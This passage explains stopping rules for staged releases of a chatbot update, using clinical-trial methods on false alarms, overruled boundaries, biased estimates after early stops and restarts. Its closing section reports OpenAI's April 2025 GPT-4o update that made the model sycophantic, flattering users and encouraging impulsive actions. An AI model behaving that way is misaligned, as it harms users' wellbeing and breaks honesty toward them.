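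The split between the groups can also fail. If the software should assign half the users to each version but one group ends up noticeably smaller, engineers call this a sample ratio mismatch. The cause may be a faulty hash function that assigns users unevenly, or an error in later processing. In one experiment cited in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, a cleaning step mistakenly removed users of the new version, and their results affected how likely they were to be removed.

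Experimenters usually check the split once, after collecting the data, when it is too late to save the experiment. With the count test, they can check it continuously by recording which group each new user joins. Suppose the chatbot's new version loses 1% of its conversations before logging them, and each conversation comes from a different person. The expected z would be 1.7 on day 2, 3.6 on day 3 and 6.2 on day 4. In a real rollout, the team should compare the numbers of users rather than conversations, since an update may change how many conversations people have.

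A clear mismatch should stop the test, whatever the other measures show. The team does not know who is missing, so stricter thresholds or more data cannot repair the comparison. Without a valid comparison, the team also cannot test for harm, so it should not widen the rollout until someone has found the fault.

Passing the check proves much less. If the only missing conversations were the 380 extra ones that the filter should have flagged by day 4, the harm would disappear from the results, but the shortfall in the group would give a z of only 0.3.

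### Automatic rollback and its price

A feature flag can make a release quick to reverse. In Uber's system, a significant worsening triggers an alert, and then either the developer or the software turns the flag off for everyone. Netflix built its test into its software delivery process. When the test detects a regression, it alerts the developers and stops the new version from going further.

A system that detects a bug in 11 seconds gains little if the alert then waits half an hour for an engineer. On day 4 of the chatbot rollout, the larger harm adds about 10 flagged conversations an hour and the tenfold increase adds about 375, so an hour's delay is tolerable for the larger harm but much more harmful for the tenfold increase. A team could let the software reverse the release when the evidence is overwhelming and leave weaker alarms to a person, provided that the team counts both thresholds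 when calculating the false alarm rate.

Lindon and colleagues warn that false alarms may lead developers to search for the cause of regressions that do not exist and to lose trust in the canary tests. A group that ships 20 harmless updates a week would have, on average, one false alarm a week at a 5% error rate. At 1%, the level in Netflix's published cases, it would have one every five weeks.

The stricter level also delays the detection of real harm. To detect the chatbot's larger harm with 90% power, Uber's formula requires about 270,000 conversations per group at a 5% error rate and about 400,000 at 1%. On the ramp, the larger sample adds about six hours on day 4 and 65 flagged conversations.

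## Why a stop decision takes precedence over another look

Suppose z for the chatbot update is 2.4 at the end of day 2, and the team had agreed to stop at 2.19. Day 3 would bring more than three times as much data as the first two days together, so somebody proposes leaving the rollout running and looking again tomorrow. The proposal sounds careful, and in most research more data is the right response to a doubtful result. The case for stopping first rests on five premises:

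1. The error rates that justified the threshold hold only for a team that stops when z crosses it.
2. A look at new data requires more people to use a version that may be harming them.
3. A pause ends that exposure, and the analysis can go on without it.
4. Some stop conditions are not statistical claims, so more data cannot answer them.
5. The people who want the release have a motive to ask for another look.

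These premises are not equally strong. In particular, the price of further exposure depends on costs that differ from one release to the next.

### Waiting for a second crossing

Hagar and colleagues describe how to calculate the error rates of a sequential design by simulation. For each simulated experiment, they find the first analysis at which the results cross a stopping threshold, and they ignore everything after it. The 5% false alarm rate of the chatbot's threshold also assumes that the team stops at the first crossing. If the team looks again after a crossing, it is following a different rule with different error rates.

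Suppose that after a crossing on any of the first three days, the team keeps to the timetable and stops only if z is above 2.19 again the next day. On day 4, the last day with a control group, one crossing is enough. The table compares this rule with stopping at the first crossing and with a third rule, which has a higher threshold on the first three days. (The figures for the new rules come from the normal distribution with the correlations between looks given earlier.)

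| Rule | False alarms | Larger harm stopped by day 2 | Larger harm stopped by day 3 | Average extra flagged conversations (larger harm) | Milder harm missed by day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first z above 2.19 | 5% | 43% | 97% | 93 | 25% |
| Wait for a second crossing | 1.7% | 6% | 40% | 275 | 28% |
| Stop at the first z above 3, 3, 3 and 2.2 | 1.7% | 15% | 85% | 151 | 28% |

Waiting for confirmation reduces false alarms, but it triples the number of harmful conversations. A team that wants fewer false alarms can do much better by raising the early thresholds. The last rule has the same false alarm rate as the second and misses the milder harm equally often, but does little more than half the damage. It stops the rollout at once when the evidence is strong, whereas the second rule imposes the same delay whether the evidence is strong or weak.

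If the larger harm crosses the threshold on day 2, it has a 99% chance of crossing again on day 3. Waiting the extra day would then confirm what the team already had reason to believe, while allowing 100 more harmful conversations. A harmless update that crosses on day 2 has only about a 14% chance of crossing again, so the extra look does separate the two cases well.

The extra look is less reliable for the milder harm. In 36% of the rollouts where z crosses 2.19 on day 2 under that harm, it is back below 2.19 on day 3, although the update is still worse. Chance is more likely to have raised a z that has just crossed a threshold than to have lowered it, so z tends to fall afterwards even when the harm is real. A team that keeps looking until z drops below the threshold will therefore release some harmful updates it had already detected.

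### What one more day costs

If the worsening of 0.5 per 1,000 is real, another day at the 20% stage means 100 extra harmful conversations. Let p be the probability that the worsening is real, c the cost of one harmful conversation and D the cost of delaying a harmless update by a day. Continuing is worse than pausing when

100 × p × c > (1 − p) × D

The delay counts only if the update is harmless, because the company would have to withdraw a harmful one anyway. The two sides are equal when p = D/(100c + D).

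The team can estimate p from its earlier releases. Suppose that one update in ten adds 0.5 flagged conversations per 1,000 and the rest are harmless. A z of 2.4 on day 2 is 16 times as likely if the update is harmful as if it is harmless, which raises the odds of harm from 1 to 9 to 16 to 9, or a probability of 64%. A z of 1.5 gives a probability of 24%. The table assumes that a day's delay costs $2,000.

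| z at the end of day 2 | Cost of one harmful conversation | Expected cost of continuing for a day | Expected cost of pausing for a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | $50 | $3,200 | $720 |
| 1.5 | $50 | $1,190 | $1,530 |
| 2.4 | $5 | $320 | $720 |

At $50 a conversation, pausing is better whenever p is above 29%, so the team should pause at a z of 2.4 and continue at 1.5. At $5, it should continue unless p is above 80%. The premise about exposure therefore justifies stopping only when the harm is costly compared with the delay, and a team can make that judgement before the rollout, when it sets the threshold.

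The calculation so far leaves out what the team would learn. If V is the value of information that only further exposure can provide, continuing is worse when

100 × p × c > (1 − p) × D + V

For the first case in the table, continuing is justified only if V exceeds $2,480, which is possible. Suppose the team would learn nothing from a pause and would then hold the update back for another six days of rework. Those days are wasted if the update is harmless, at an average cost of 0.36 × $12,000, or about $4,300. The data from day 3 would save about $3,900 of that, allowing for the few mistakes the team would still make with them. Since this is more than $2,480, continuing would be cheaper.

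Some clinical trials plan for this kind of calculation. The protocol of *Pressure RElieving Support SUrfaces* schedules the first interim analysis after 300 events, which is also the minimum for the trial's economic evaluation. If the monitoring committee recommends stopping for futility, meaning the trial has become unlikely to show a benefit, the protocol provides for an expected-value-of-sample calculation.

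### Pausing while the analysis continues

The team can usually learn something during a pause, contrary to the premise of the argument for continuing. By the end of day 2, the team should have about 270 flagged conversations from the two groups. At five minutes each, four people could read them all in a working day. They might find that the filter has misread a harmless new phrase, or that the new version gives bad advice on one subject. The team can also run stored requests through both versions without showing anybody the answers.

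In the case with a z of 2.4, a day's pause costs $720 on average, and another day of exposure costs $3,200. Pausing first is therefore cheaper if reading the existing data settles the question more than about 23% of the time, even if the team must resume exposure whenever it doesn't. This argument relies heavily on the premise that the team can analyze data while exposure is paused. That lets the team stop and still learn from existing data before deciding whether to expose more users.

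A pause has to take all traffic off the new version, though. If the team only stops widening the rollout and leaves the new version at 20% of traffic, it should still expect 100 extra harmful conversations a day.

Trials can also separate the two, though less easily. PANDA's *Group Sequential Design (GSD)*, an online guide for trial designers, notes that patients may still be waiting for their assigned treatment when the trial stops. It recommends analysing the data and passing on the decision quickly, and mentions that some trials pause in the meantime if patients are joining fast. A patient partway through treatment may be unable to stop safely overnight, whereas a chatbot company can usually switch its users back in minutes.

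The existing data may not be enough to tell whether the rate has risen, for example if the flagged conversations look alike in both groups. To get new data, the team has to decide deliberately to expose people again, with a plan for the next test.

### Stop conditions that no p-value can answer

A stop condition may also be a single event, such as the chatbot giving one user instructions for suicide, the filter failing, or the head of safety ordering a halt. If the team has agreed to halt exposure after such an event, the z-statistic at a later look doesn't change whether the event happened.

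A statistical test would be almost useless after a single severe event, because significance at the 5% level takes at least five cases. A team that insists on significance would therefore have to wait for at least four more cases. An agreement to stop after one case depends on how severe the event is and how plausibly the new version caused it, as with the suspected vaccine injury in AstraZeneca's trials.

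More data cannot repair a broken measurement. If the filter was down for half of day 3, a z of 0.3 no longer supports the conclusion it seemed to support, and collecting new data after a repair exposes more users before anybody knows what happened to the earlier ones.

An order to stop from the person with authority needs no statistical support either. That person may know about a legal problem or a complaint that is not in the data. An engineer who thinks the order is mistaken may argue against it, but has no authority to continue the rollout, even if z is low.

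PANDA notes that stopping a trial over a safety concern typically does not require a formal stopping rule. This flexibility is useful, but it leaves room for argument when the team needs to decide quickly. A rollout team can avoid much of that argument by writing down beforehand which events count as severe and who has the authority to stop the rollout.

### Who asks for another look

People who want the release ask for another day at the same stage after an alarm, but rarely after a quiet day. If the team grants these requests, it looks again only when the result is bad, which is how the second-crossing rule works. A fair policy of gathering more data in doubtful cases would also let a sceptic demand another day at 5% of traffic after a z of 1.9.

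The same motive can lead a team to add or move looks because of the results. To prevent this in trials, FDA's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019) recommends that companies agree in advance on how they will decide whether to change the number or timing of looks, and that they base any changes only on information independent of the estimated effect, such as how fast patients are enrolling.

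Late changes can cast doubt on a result even when nobody intended to manipulate it. In 2022, a trial tested the drug sabizabulin in patients hospitalised with COVID-19. It was planned for 300 patients, with an interim analysis after 150. On 29 March, ten days before that analysis, the company reduced the total to 210, when 198 patients had already enrolled. This raised the information fraction at the interim analysis from 50% to 71.4%, and the p-value threshold for stopping for benefit from 0.003 to 0.016.

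The committee recommended stopping because the drug appeared to work. At day 60, 78.4% of patients on the drug were alive, compared with 58.6% on placebo. But PANDA recounts that the FDA had several concerns, including the trial's small size, the high death rate on placebo and differences in other treatment between the groups. The regulatory briefing also drew attention to the changed threshold. PANDA recommends planning looks in advance partly so that researchers don't seem to be making up the rules as they go.

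A release owner with a stake in the outcome can still be right. The owner may be the only one who knows that the logging changed on day 2, and reviewers need to hear that. The owner's stake is a reason to fix the stopping rule before anyone knows whom it will disappoint, and to give the decision to someone else.

### Binding and non-binding boundaries

All of this assumes the team treats its threshold as a rule. In many trials, the committee treats some boundaries as guidelines, and the effect on the error rates depends on which boundary it overrules.

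A team that continues a rollout past a harm boundary lowers its false alarm rate but becomes more likely to miss real harm, as trial committees do when they continue past theirs. The team can therefore truthfully say that its type I error is still under control, but this doesn't protect users from the harm it misses.

Lan, Lachin and Bautista (2003), in *Over‐ruling a group sequential boundary*, studied the corresponding case for benefit, in which a trial continues after showing that a treatment works. Their method lets researchers "buy back" the alpha already spent and use it at later looks. They found that this had a negligible effect on the final type I error and on power with O'Brien–Fleming-type spending, and caused a small additional loss of power with Pocock-type boundaries. After buying back the alpha, researchers could use the single-look threshold, such as 1.96 for a one-sided 2.5%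 test, at all remaining looks.

For the chatbot, after overruling an alarm at 2.19, the team would stop at the next z above 1.645. The false alarm rate cannot exceed 5%, because the lower threshold applies only to updates that have already crossed the higher one. This change lets the overruled alarm influence later looks, but it doesn't undo the exposure between the alarm and the stop.

Whether a boundary is binding matters most when another boundary depends on it. A futility boundary stops some trials that would otherwise have gone on to find a false benefit, which reduces the type I error. Rufibach and Wolbers (2023) explain in *Efficient use of interims* that designers can use this reduction to lower the threshold for benefit. The futility boundary is then binding, because the lower threshold is valid only if the trial stops when it crosses that boundary. If the designers keep the original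 threshold, the futility boundary is non-binding, and the committee may overrule it without raising the type I error above its limit.

A rollout has the same structure if the team watches for harm on days 1 to 3 and tests non-inferiority on day 4. Some updates whose harm exactly equals the tolerance of 0.3 per 1,000 would pass the final test by luck, but the harm boundary of 2.19 stops a few of them first.

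| Design | Threshold for the final non-inferiority test | False releases if the team obeys every harm stop | False releases if the team ignores them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding harm boundary | 1.545 | 5% | 6.1% |
| Non-binding harm boundary | 1.645 | 4.2% | 5% |

The binding design gains almost nothing here, since a harmless update already has a 99% chance of passing on day 4. Rufibach and Wolbers also call the gain in power small and advise against binding futility boundaries, which force a committee to stop. Health authorities discourage them too. The FDA says it will probably regard a trial that continues past a binding futility boundary as having failed to show a benefit, whatever the final result.

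Another reason ICH prefers non-binding futility rules is that the decision to continue may depend on safety or other results that the boundary does not cover. In its comments on the draft, the MRC Biostatistics Unit at Cambridge asked for a clearer explanation of when this flexibility is desirable, and for simulations of what happens when a trial departs from its planned rule. *Optimal futility stopping boundaries for binary endpoints* presents a design that keeps its type I error rate even if researchers ignore the stopping rule and always continue to the second stage.

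"Non-binding" is thus a narrow technical term meaning that one error rate stays controlled even if the stop is overruled. It does not imply that the stop was optional for the people exposed, and in a rollout another error rate may matter more.

### Objections to automatic stops

An automatic stop produces more false alarms than a cautious committee would, and false alarms delay benefits. In the earlier example, one update in ten is harmful. For every ten updates, stopping at the first crossing instead of waiting for a second causes about 0.3 more false alarms, which cost about $600 at $2,000 each. It also prevents about 180 harmful conversations, worth $9,100, so stopping at the first crossing is clearly better. But if a harmful conversation costs $5 and each false alarm loses a week, the false alarms cost about $4,200 and the benefit is only $910. In that case, the team should have chosen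 a higher threshold.

A more troubling case is an update that also fixes a harm. Suppose the new version adds 0.5 flagged conversations per 1,000 but prevents 0.8 equally serious conversations of another kind. At 20% of traffic, each day's pause prevents 100 harmful conversations but allows 160 others. Unlike the loss from an ordinary delay, this one occurs even if the worsening is real, so it counts in full against pausing, without the factor of 1 − p.

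If there's time, the team can release the fix separately, or include both harms in one measure, as the Women's Health Initiative did with its global index. There may not be time if attackers are using a security hole in the old version, and going back to that version could be worse than any plausible defect in the new one. In that case the team should continue the rollout, and a well-written rule would have named this exception.

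People also learn to ignore stops that come too often. Colleagues notice the share of alarms that are false, which can be high even when the false alarm rate is only 5%. If one update in ten has the larger harm, a threshold of 2.19 stops about 45 harmless updates and nearly 100 harmful ones in every 1,000, so 31% of the alarms are false. If only one in 100 is harmful, 83% of the alarms are false. A defender of the rule can make each stop less disruptive, with a quick rollback and a review on the same day, so that nobody has much reason to resist. The objection still holds for a company whose updates seldom do harm. It needs stricter thresholds, although even at a false alarm rate of 1.7%, 63% of its alarms would be false.

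The strongest objection to giving a stop decision precedence is that the stopping rule can be wrong. A typing error that changes the threshold from 2.19 to 0.19 would stop 42% of harmless updates on day 1. Less obvious mistakes are common in clinical trials too. Li, Herrmann and Rauch (2020) report in *Optimality criteria for futility stopping boundaries for group sequential designs* that futility boundaries often have little or no theoretical justification. The textbook *Statistical Monitoring of Clinical Trials* (2006) argues that monitors need latitude to respond to unexpected findings, and warns that nobody can put a trial back on track after stopping it prematurely.

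In a rollout, it is better to obey the faulty rule first and correct it during the pause, because a pause can usually be reversed and a harmful conversation can't. The textbook's warning applies to trials, whose committees have more discretion because stopping may be final. It also applies to the rare software release that can't be reversed safely, for example because the new version has converted users' data to a format that the old one can't read. An automatic rollback could then do more damage than the defect.

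A rule can also fail to stop a harmful rollout, as the O'Brien–Fleming-type boundary would on day 1 if the harm were tenfold. The team can let many people overrule the rule to stop a rollout, though this may add a false alarm, but it should let very few overrule a stop to continue one.

### Who may overrule a stop

The stop should take effect before anyone discusses overruling it. Otherwise exposure continues during the discussion, and anyone who wants to keep the rollout going can do so by prolonging the discussion.

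One named person, chosen before the rollout, should have the power to resume exposure, with a deputy for nights and holidays. ICH expects the people who see unblinded interim results to be free of conflicts of interest, uninvolved in running the trial and from outside the company. A software company may not meet all these conditions for a routine update, but it can at least exclude the release's owner and anyone whose bonus depends on the launch date. The owner can still supply evidence and argue the case.

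Some stops should not be open to overruling. If the measurement is broken, someone has to repair it, because approval cannot replace the missing data. If a person with authority ordered the stop, only that person or a superior should lift it. If the plan made a boundary binding, a team that continues past it gives up the error rates it promised and should not later report that the release passed the planned test.

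For other stops, the plan can list in advance the acceptable grounds for overruling them. ICH recommends that a trial's plan acknowledge possible departures from its rule and outline the factors that might lead to them. If valid results require strict adherence, the protocol should say so. *The adaptive designs CONSORT extension (ACE) statement*, a reporting checklist for trials, recommends stating whether each rule was binding, so that readers can judge the effect of overruling it.

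The record for a rollout can be short, but the person who overrules the stop should write it before seeing any new data. It should contain:

- the stop condition, the result that met it and the data behind that result
- the reason for continuing, and whether the plan had foreseen it
- the expected harm from the added exposure
- the effect on the rates of false alarms, missed harm and false release
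- the result or time at which exposure will end again

For the chatbot, the entry might read: "On day 2, z was 2.4, above the threshold of 2.19. Reviewers read all the flagged conversations and traced the excess to a filter rule that misclassified a new greeting. If they are wrong, another day at 20% will cause about 100 harmful conversations. The team will stop again if z exceeds 1.645, or after one day if nobody has renewed the permission."

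## Analysis after a stop, and restarting

After the chatbot team takes all traffic off the update, it still has the stored conversations from two randomly formed groups, and complaints about the last few days may still arrive. These data need careful interpretation because a high result triggered the stop.

### Results that arrive after the crossing

Overrunning data are data that arrive after a result has crossed a stopping boundary. In *Overrunning in clinical trials*, Baldi, Azzolina and colleagues (2020) name the delay between recruiting patients and observing their outcomes as the main cause. In ASCLEPIOS, a stroke trial that measured outcomes after 90 days, recruitment ended when an analysis of 140 patients suggested that the drug was ineffective, and the final analysis included 229 patients.

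Regulators accept including such data, according to Baldi and colleagues. *GOST*, a trial design for pandemics, adds the condition that stopping the trial must not have changed the patients' treatment. This condition can fail after a stop for harm, when doctors withdraw the drug from patients still taking it. For the chatbot, the analysis should include a late complaint about a conversation on day 2, but not what the same user does after the rollback, because that user is back on the old version.

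Suppose z was 2.4 at the end of day 2, above the threshold of 2.19, but the release had already moved to 20% of traffic. Another 15,000 conversations per group took place before the rollback, and the filter flagged equal numbers of them in both groups. Pooling all the conversations gives a z of √(60/75) × 2.4, or 2.15, which is below the threshold.

Under the deletion method, the analyst replaces the look that stopped the test with one that includes the extra data. The alarm on day 2 then disappears. Hall and Ding (2008), in *Sequential tests and estimates after overrunning based on p-value combination*, instead keep the two parts separate and combine them:

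combined z = w₁ × z₁ + w₂ × z₂

Here z₂ comes from the extra data alone, and z₁ is the z-value corresponding to the sequential test's p-value. The weights are the square roots of each part's share of the information, so their squares add up to 1. For the chatbot, a harmless update has a 2.1% chance of stopping on day 1 or reaching 2.4 on day 2, which gives a z₁ of 2.02. With a z₂ of 0, the combined z is 1.81 and the p-value is 3.5%, still below the permitted 5%. Part of the disagreement arises because 2.19 is the threshold for a single look, while 5% is the total permitted across all four.

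Baldi and colleagues simulated trials that had only just crossed an O'Brien–Fleming boundary. Adding 5–10% more data could lower the chance of confirming the original conclusion to below 60%, even when the treatment worked, because a result so close to the boundary can easily fall back across it. The deletion method and a method based on repeated confidence intervals reversed conclusions most readily. Combining p-values with weights fixed in advance never reversed a conclusion, even when the treatment had no effect, so its stability is not evidence that the original conclusion was right.

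A weaker signal does not show that the stop was a mistake. Even if the update really adds 0.5 flagged conversations per 1,000, the extra 15,000 conversations have a 19% chance of bringing a z of 2.4 below 2.19. If one update in ten is harmful, as assumed earlier, the equal counts lower the probability of harm from 64% to 53%. At $50 for each harmful conversation, pausing was cheaper if that probability was above 29%. The drugs in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial turned out to be lethal, even though the unreported deaths would also have weakened the early signal.

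### Why the estimate at a crossing is too large

The team also needs to know how large the harm was, to account for the damage and to plan the next test. The observed difference at the stop is usually a poor estimate of it. To reach a z of 2.19 on day 2, the difference must be at least 2.19 × 0.258, or 0.56 per 1,000. If the true harm is 0.5 per 1,000, any observed difference that triggers a stop on day 2 therefore overstates it.

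| Day of the stop | Smallest difference that triggers it, per 1,000 | Average difference observed when the true harm is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1.38 | 1.67 |
| Day 2 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Day 3 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Day 4 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

(The averages come from the normal distribution with the correlations between looks given earlier.)

Over all rollouts with this harm, the average estimate is 0.66, about a third too high. Stops on the last two days give slightly low estimates, because the updates that looked worst had already been stopped. For the milder harm of 0.2, every stop before day 4 overestimates the harm.

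This affects the sample size for the next test. A single test at a threshold of 1.645 needs about 137,000 conversations per group for 90% power against a harm of 0.5. A team that planned around the estimate of 0.74 would collect only about 62,000 per group, which gives 63% power against the real harm of 0.5.

### The dispute over trials stopped for benefit

Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, measured how much early stopping exaggerates treatment effects in medicine. They compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials that addressed the same 63 medical questions but had not stopped early. Reviewers who could not see the results judged whether the trials were similar enough to compare.

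The main measure was the relative risk in the stopped trials divided by the relative risk in the trials that had not stopped early. A relative risk of 0.8 means that treated patients had 20% fewer bad outcomes, so a ratio below 1 means that the stopped trials showed the larger benefit. The average ratio was 0.71 (95% interval 0.65 to 0.77). If the other trials showed a 20% reduction, the stopped ones would typically show a 43% reduction. For 39 of the 63 questions, the pooled results of the trials that had not stopped early showed no significant benefit.

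| Outcome events in the stopped trial | Ratio of relative risks |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 | 0.37 |
| 200 to 500 | 0.65 |
| More than 500 | 0.88 |

Once Bassler and colleagues accounted for the number of events, having a formal stopping rule made no significant difference. They also wrote that estimates of harm are equally open to this bias. The chatbot team would have about 45 flagged conversations in total on day 1 and 270 on day 2.

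Four letters criticizing the review appeared together as *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (2010). Scott Berry, Carlin and Connor objected that the review had sorted trials by their results. A trial stops early because its interim result is good, so the comparison group lacks the trials that did best. Goodman, Donald Berry and Wittes argued that bias is a property of a procedure, not of a subset of its results, and that leaving stopped trials out of a pooled analysis would create a bias. Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming accepted that trials stopped early tend to overestimate effects, but considered this a reason to adjust the estimates rather than to avoid stopping early.

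Guyatt, Bassler and Montori replied that they had also compared the stopped trials with all trials, including the stopped ones, and that the ratio was still 0.85. They preferred real data to simulations because journals publish striking results more readily and an apparent success may discourage later trials.

The chatbot example supports the critics on pooling. Weighting each rollout's estimate by its number of conversations gives an average of exactly 0.5 across all rollouts with the larger harm, because the few large samples offset the many small ones. Leaving out the stops on days 1 and 2 would lower that average to 0.46. The ratio of 0.71 therefore probably overstates the problem. But Bassler and colleagues are right about readers who have a single early stop and no other results to pool with it, which is the usual situation for a release team.

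### Adjusted estimates

*Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I* (2021) divides the available corrections into those that remove the bias and those that only reduce it. Removing the bias can make an estimate much less precise. *Development of the ICH E20 Guideline on Adaptive Designs in Clinical Trials*, a presentation by Bretz, Rantell and Koch, quotes the draft guideline's position on this trade-off, that the main estimate should generally have little or no bias.

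For the chatbot's z of 2.4 on day 2, the observed increase is 0.62 per 1,000. Three corrections give very different answers:

- The median-unbiased estimate is 0.60. This is the true harm at which a result at least this extreme would occur half the time, counting a stop on day 1 as more extreme. Over many rollouts it is too high as often as too low.
- An estimate that corrects for having stopped on day 2 in particular is about −0.5, which would make the update an improvement. A z of 2.4 is so close to the threshold that it looks like a lucky crossing.
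- An estimate that uses the company's history is 0.32, the 64% probability of harm multiplied by 0.5. Goodman and his colleagues recommended shrinking estimates in this way, towards what is plausible from other studies.

If the history is relevant, the third is the most useful for deciding what to do next. The second is too unstable to use alone. A team with this choice could easily pick the answer it likes, so *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (2022) recommends specifying the estimation method in the analysis plan.

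### Aducanumab

In March 2019, Biogen and Eisai (2019) announced that they were ending ENGAGE and EMERGE, two large trials of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. An independent committee's futility analysis had indicated that neither was likely to succeed. About half of the participants had completed the planned 78 weeks, according to RxFiles' *EMERGE ENGAGE Trial Summary* (2022).

Data that arrived later changed the result of one trial. In October 2019, Biogen reported that the high dose had slowed cognitive decline by about a quarter in EMERGE, while the identical ENGAGE trial showed no benefit (Alzforum, *Exposure, Exposure, Exposure*). Biogen attributed the difference to ENGAGE's participants having received less of the high dose, because the maximum for carriers of a risk gene had risen midway through the trials. It pointed to a subset of ENGAGE participants with the highest exposure, who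 had responded much as those in EMERGE did. Biogen made that comparison after seeing the results.

The FDA's briefing document treated EMERGE as persuasive despite ENGAGE, but the agency's statistical reviewers dissented and wanted a new trial (Pink Sheet's *Biogen’s Aducanumab*). In November 2020 the advisory committee voted 8 to 1, with 2 uncertain, that EMERGE on its own did not show that the drug worked (Pharmacy Times' *FDA Committee Does Not Recommend Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer Disease*). The FDA granted accelerated approval on 7 June 2021, against the committee's advice and its own statisticians' opinion, as the biostatistician Scott Emerson recounts in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab in Alzheimer’s Disease* (2022).

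The late data were legitimate evidence, and a forecast of failure made halfway through can be wrong. The problem was that two trials with the same design disagreed. If a drug does nothing, each trial has a 2.5% chance of a false success, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 4.9%, while the chance that both do is 0.06%. An explanation found by searching the failed trial cannot substitute for success in both trials, but it can supply a hypothesis for a third, which the statistical reviewers asked for.

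Aducanumab is a weak precedent for resuming after a stop for harm, because it was stopped for futility and the companies said explicitly that safety was not the reason. A futility stop is based on a forecast. If the forecast is wrong, people lose a useful treatment, and better results are direct evidence against it. A safety stop is a response to an injury that may already be happening, and good results on another measure are not evidence that the injury isn't occurring. Similarly, a rise in user satisfaction with the chatbot would not explain why flagged conversations had increased.

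### The Johnson & Johnson pause

On 13 April 2021, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the FDA recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. Schuchat and Marks (2021), in *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine*, reported six cases of a rare brain clot combined with low blood platelets, all in women aged 18 to 48, after more than 6.8 million doses. The pause gave the agencies time to warn doctors that heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could be dangerous for these patients.

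The CDC's vaccine advisory committee held two emergency meetings during the ten-day pause. By 21 April there were 15 confirmed cases among 7.98 million doses, three of them fatal. MacNeil, Su and colleagues (2021), in *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*, report 7.0 cases per million doses for women aged 18 to 49 and 0.9 for older women.

The committee then compared this risk with that of having fewer people vaccinated:

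| Use resumed for | Deaths from COVID-19 prevented in six months | Clotting cases expected |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 586 to 1,435 | 26 |
| Adults aged 50 and over | 54 to 257 | 2 |

On 23 April the committee voted 10 to 4 to resume use for all adults. One member did not vote because of a conflict of interest, and the four opponents wanted a stronger warning for younger women. The FDA lifted the pause the same day, added a warning about the clots to the fact sheets for patients and providers, and continued monitoring. The pause also reduced willingness to take this vaccine, which fell from 49% to 19% in surveys.

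The agencies restarted the unchanged product after they had established how often the harm occurred, who was most at risk and how to treat it, and had judged that the benefits outweighed the risk. They had not disproved the harm or fully understood its mechanism.

*Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (Oliver, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) gives later figures for checking that judgement. By the end of August, physicians had confirmed 54 cases. Of these, 39 were in people vaccinated before the pause, so the six cases known on 13 April were less than a sixth of the eventual number, although the later count also included clots outside the brain. In this case, the late data strengthened the signal. The other 15 cases followed about 6.1 million doses given after the restart, or 2.5 per million, close to the 2.7 implied by the forecast. In December 2021, when other vaccines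 were plentiful, the committee voted 15 to 0 to prefer them. The terms of a restart may therefore need to change as the available alternatives change.

### What a restart needs

A chatbot update rarely prevents deaths, so a team can seldom justify resuming with a known harm. To restart, it usually needs to either identify a cause outside the update or change the update. The proposed cause should lead to a prediction that could prove false. For example, if the excess came from a filter rule that misclassified a greeting, rescoring the stored conversations from both groups with a corrected filter should remove it. Passing that check is necessary but not sufficient, because the reviewers found the explanation by reading those same conversations.

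The restart therefore needs a fresh sample, with new groups drawn at random. If the team included the old data in the daily harm test of a repaired version, the test would start at z = 2.4. After another 10,000 conversations per group, the rollout would have a 53% chance of being stopped even if the repair had worked perfectly. The old data come from the version before the repair, and they tend to overstate its harm because the team stopped when the results looked bad.

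A fresh sample also needs a new error budget, with thresholds and a maximum sample size fixed before the first user returns. After an alarm, it is reasonable to require proof that the harm is within the tolerance before full release. At the tolerance of 0.3 per 1,000, this proof would require 380,000 conversations per group, which would take roughly eight days to collect at 5% of traffic.

The rollout should restart at 1% even if it stopped at 20%, because a repair can introduce a new defect. If that defect caused a tenfold increase in flagged conversations, the first day would add 3,600 harmful conversations at 20%, compared with 180 at 1%.

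Someone outside the release team should approve the restart, for the same reason an outsider should decide whether to overrule a stop. The people who wrote the fix are poorly placed to judge whether it addresses the cause of the stop. The approver should see that cause, the new plan and the number of earlier attempts.

### Restarting the same version until it passes

Each restart after an alarm gives an unchanged version another chance to pass by luck, so the number of attempts matters. Suppose the team discards the old data every time, repeats the four-day ramp with a threshold of 2.19, and releases the update the first time a ramp raises no alarm. The last column is for a team that instead requires one non-inferiority test at the 5% level per attempt.

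| Attempts allowed | Harmless update released | Update with the milder harm released | Update exactly at the tolerance passes non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 25% | 5% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 44% | 10% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 58% | 14% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 76% | 23% |

Restarts greatly increase the chance that a mildly harmful update will pass, but they make little difference for harmless updates, nearly all of which pass the first time. With no limit on attempts, every version with some chance of passing will eventually pass. Repeating whole rollouts creates the same problem as repeating daily analyses, and each failed attempt also exposes more users.

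The team can control the overall error rate by dividing one error budget among the attempts. If it allows 2.5% for the first non-inferiority test, 1.25% for the second, and keeps halving the allowance for each later test, the total stays below 5% however many attempts follow. The z thresholds for the first three tests are 1.96, 2.24 and 2.50. The team has to adopt this scheme before the first attempt, because a first test at the full 5% would use the whole budget.

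If the version really is unchanged, the results that stopped the first run are also still evidence about it, so the final decision should include them. Under Hall and Ding's weighting, using the observed z for simplicity, a first run that stopped at 2.4 after 60,000 conversations per group would contribute about 0.65 to the combined z for harm after a full second run of 760,000. A harmless update can usually pass despite this.

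## Stopping rules in AI model rollouts

A team can apply a stopping rule only to something it observes. In the chatbot example, the filter flags the harmful conversations, so the harm eventually appears in the data. In April 2025, however, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update whose harm did not appear in any of the measures the company was using.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI saw risks for users' mental health and for people who had come to rely on the chatbot emotionally.

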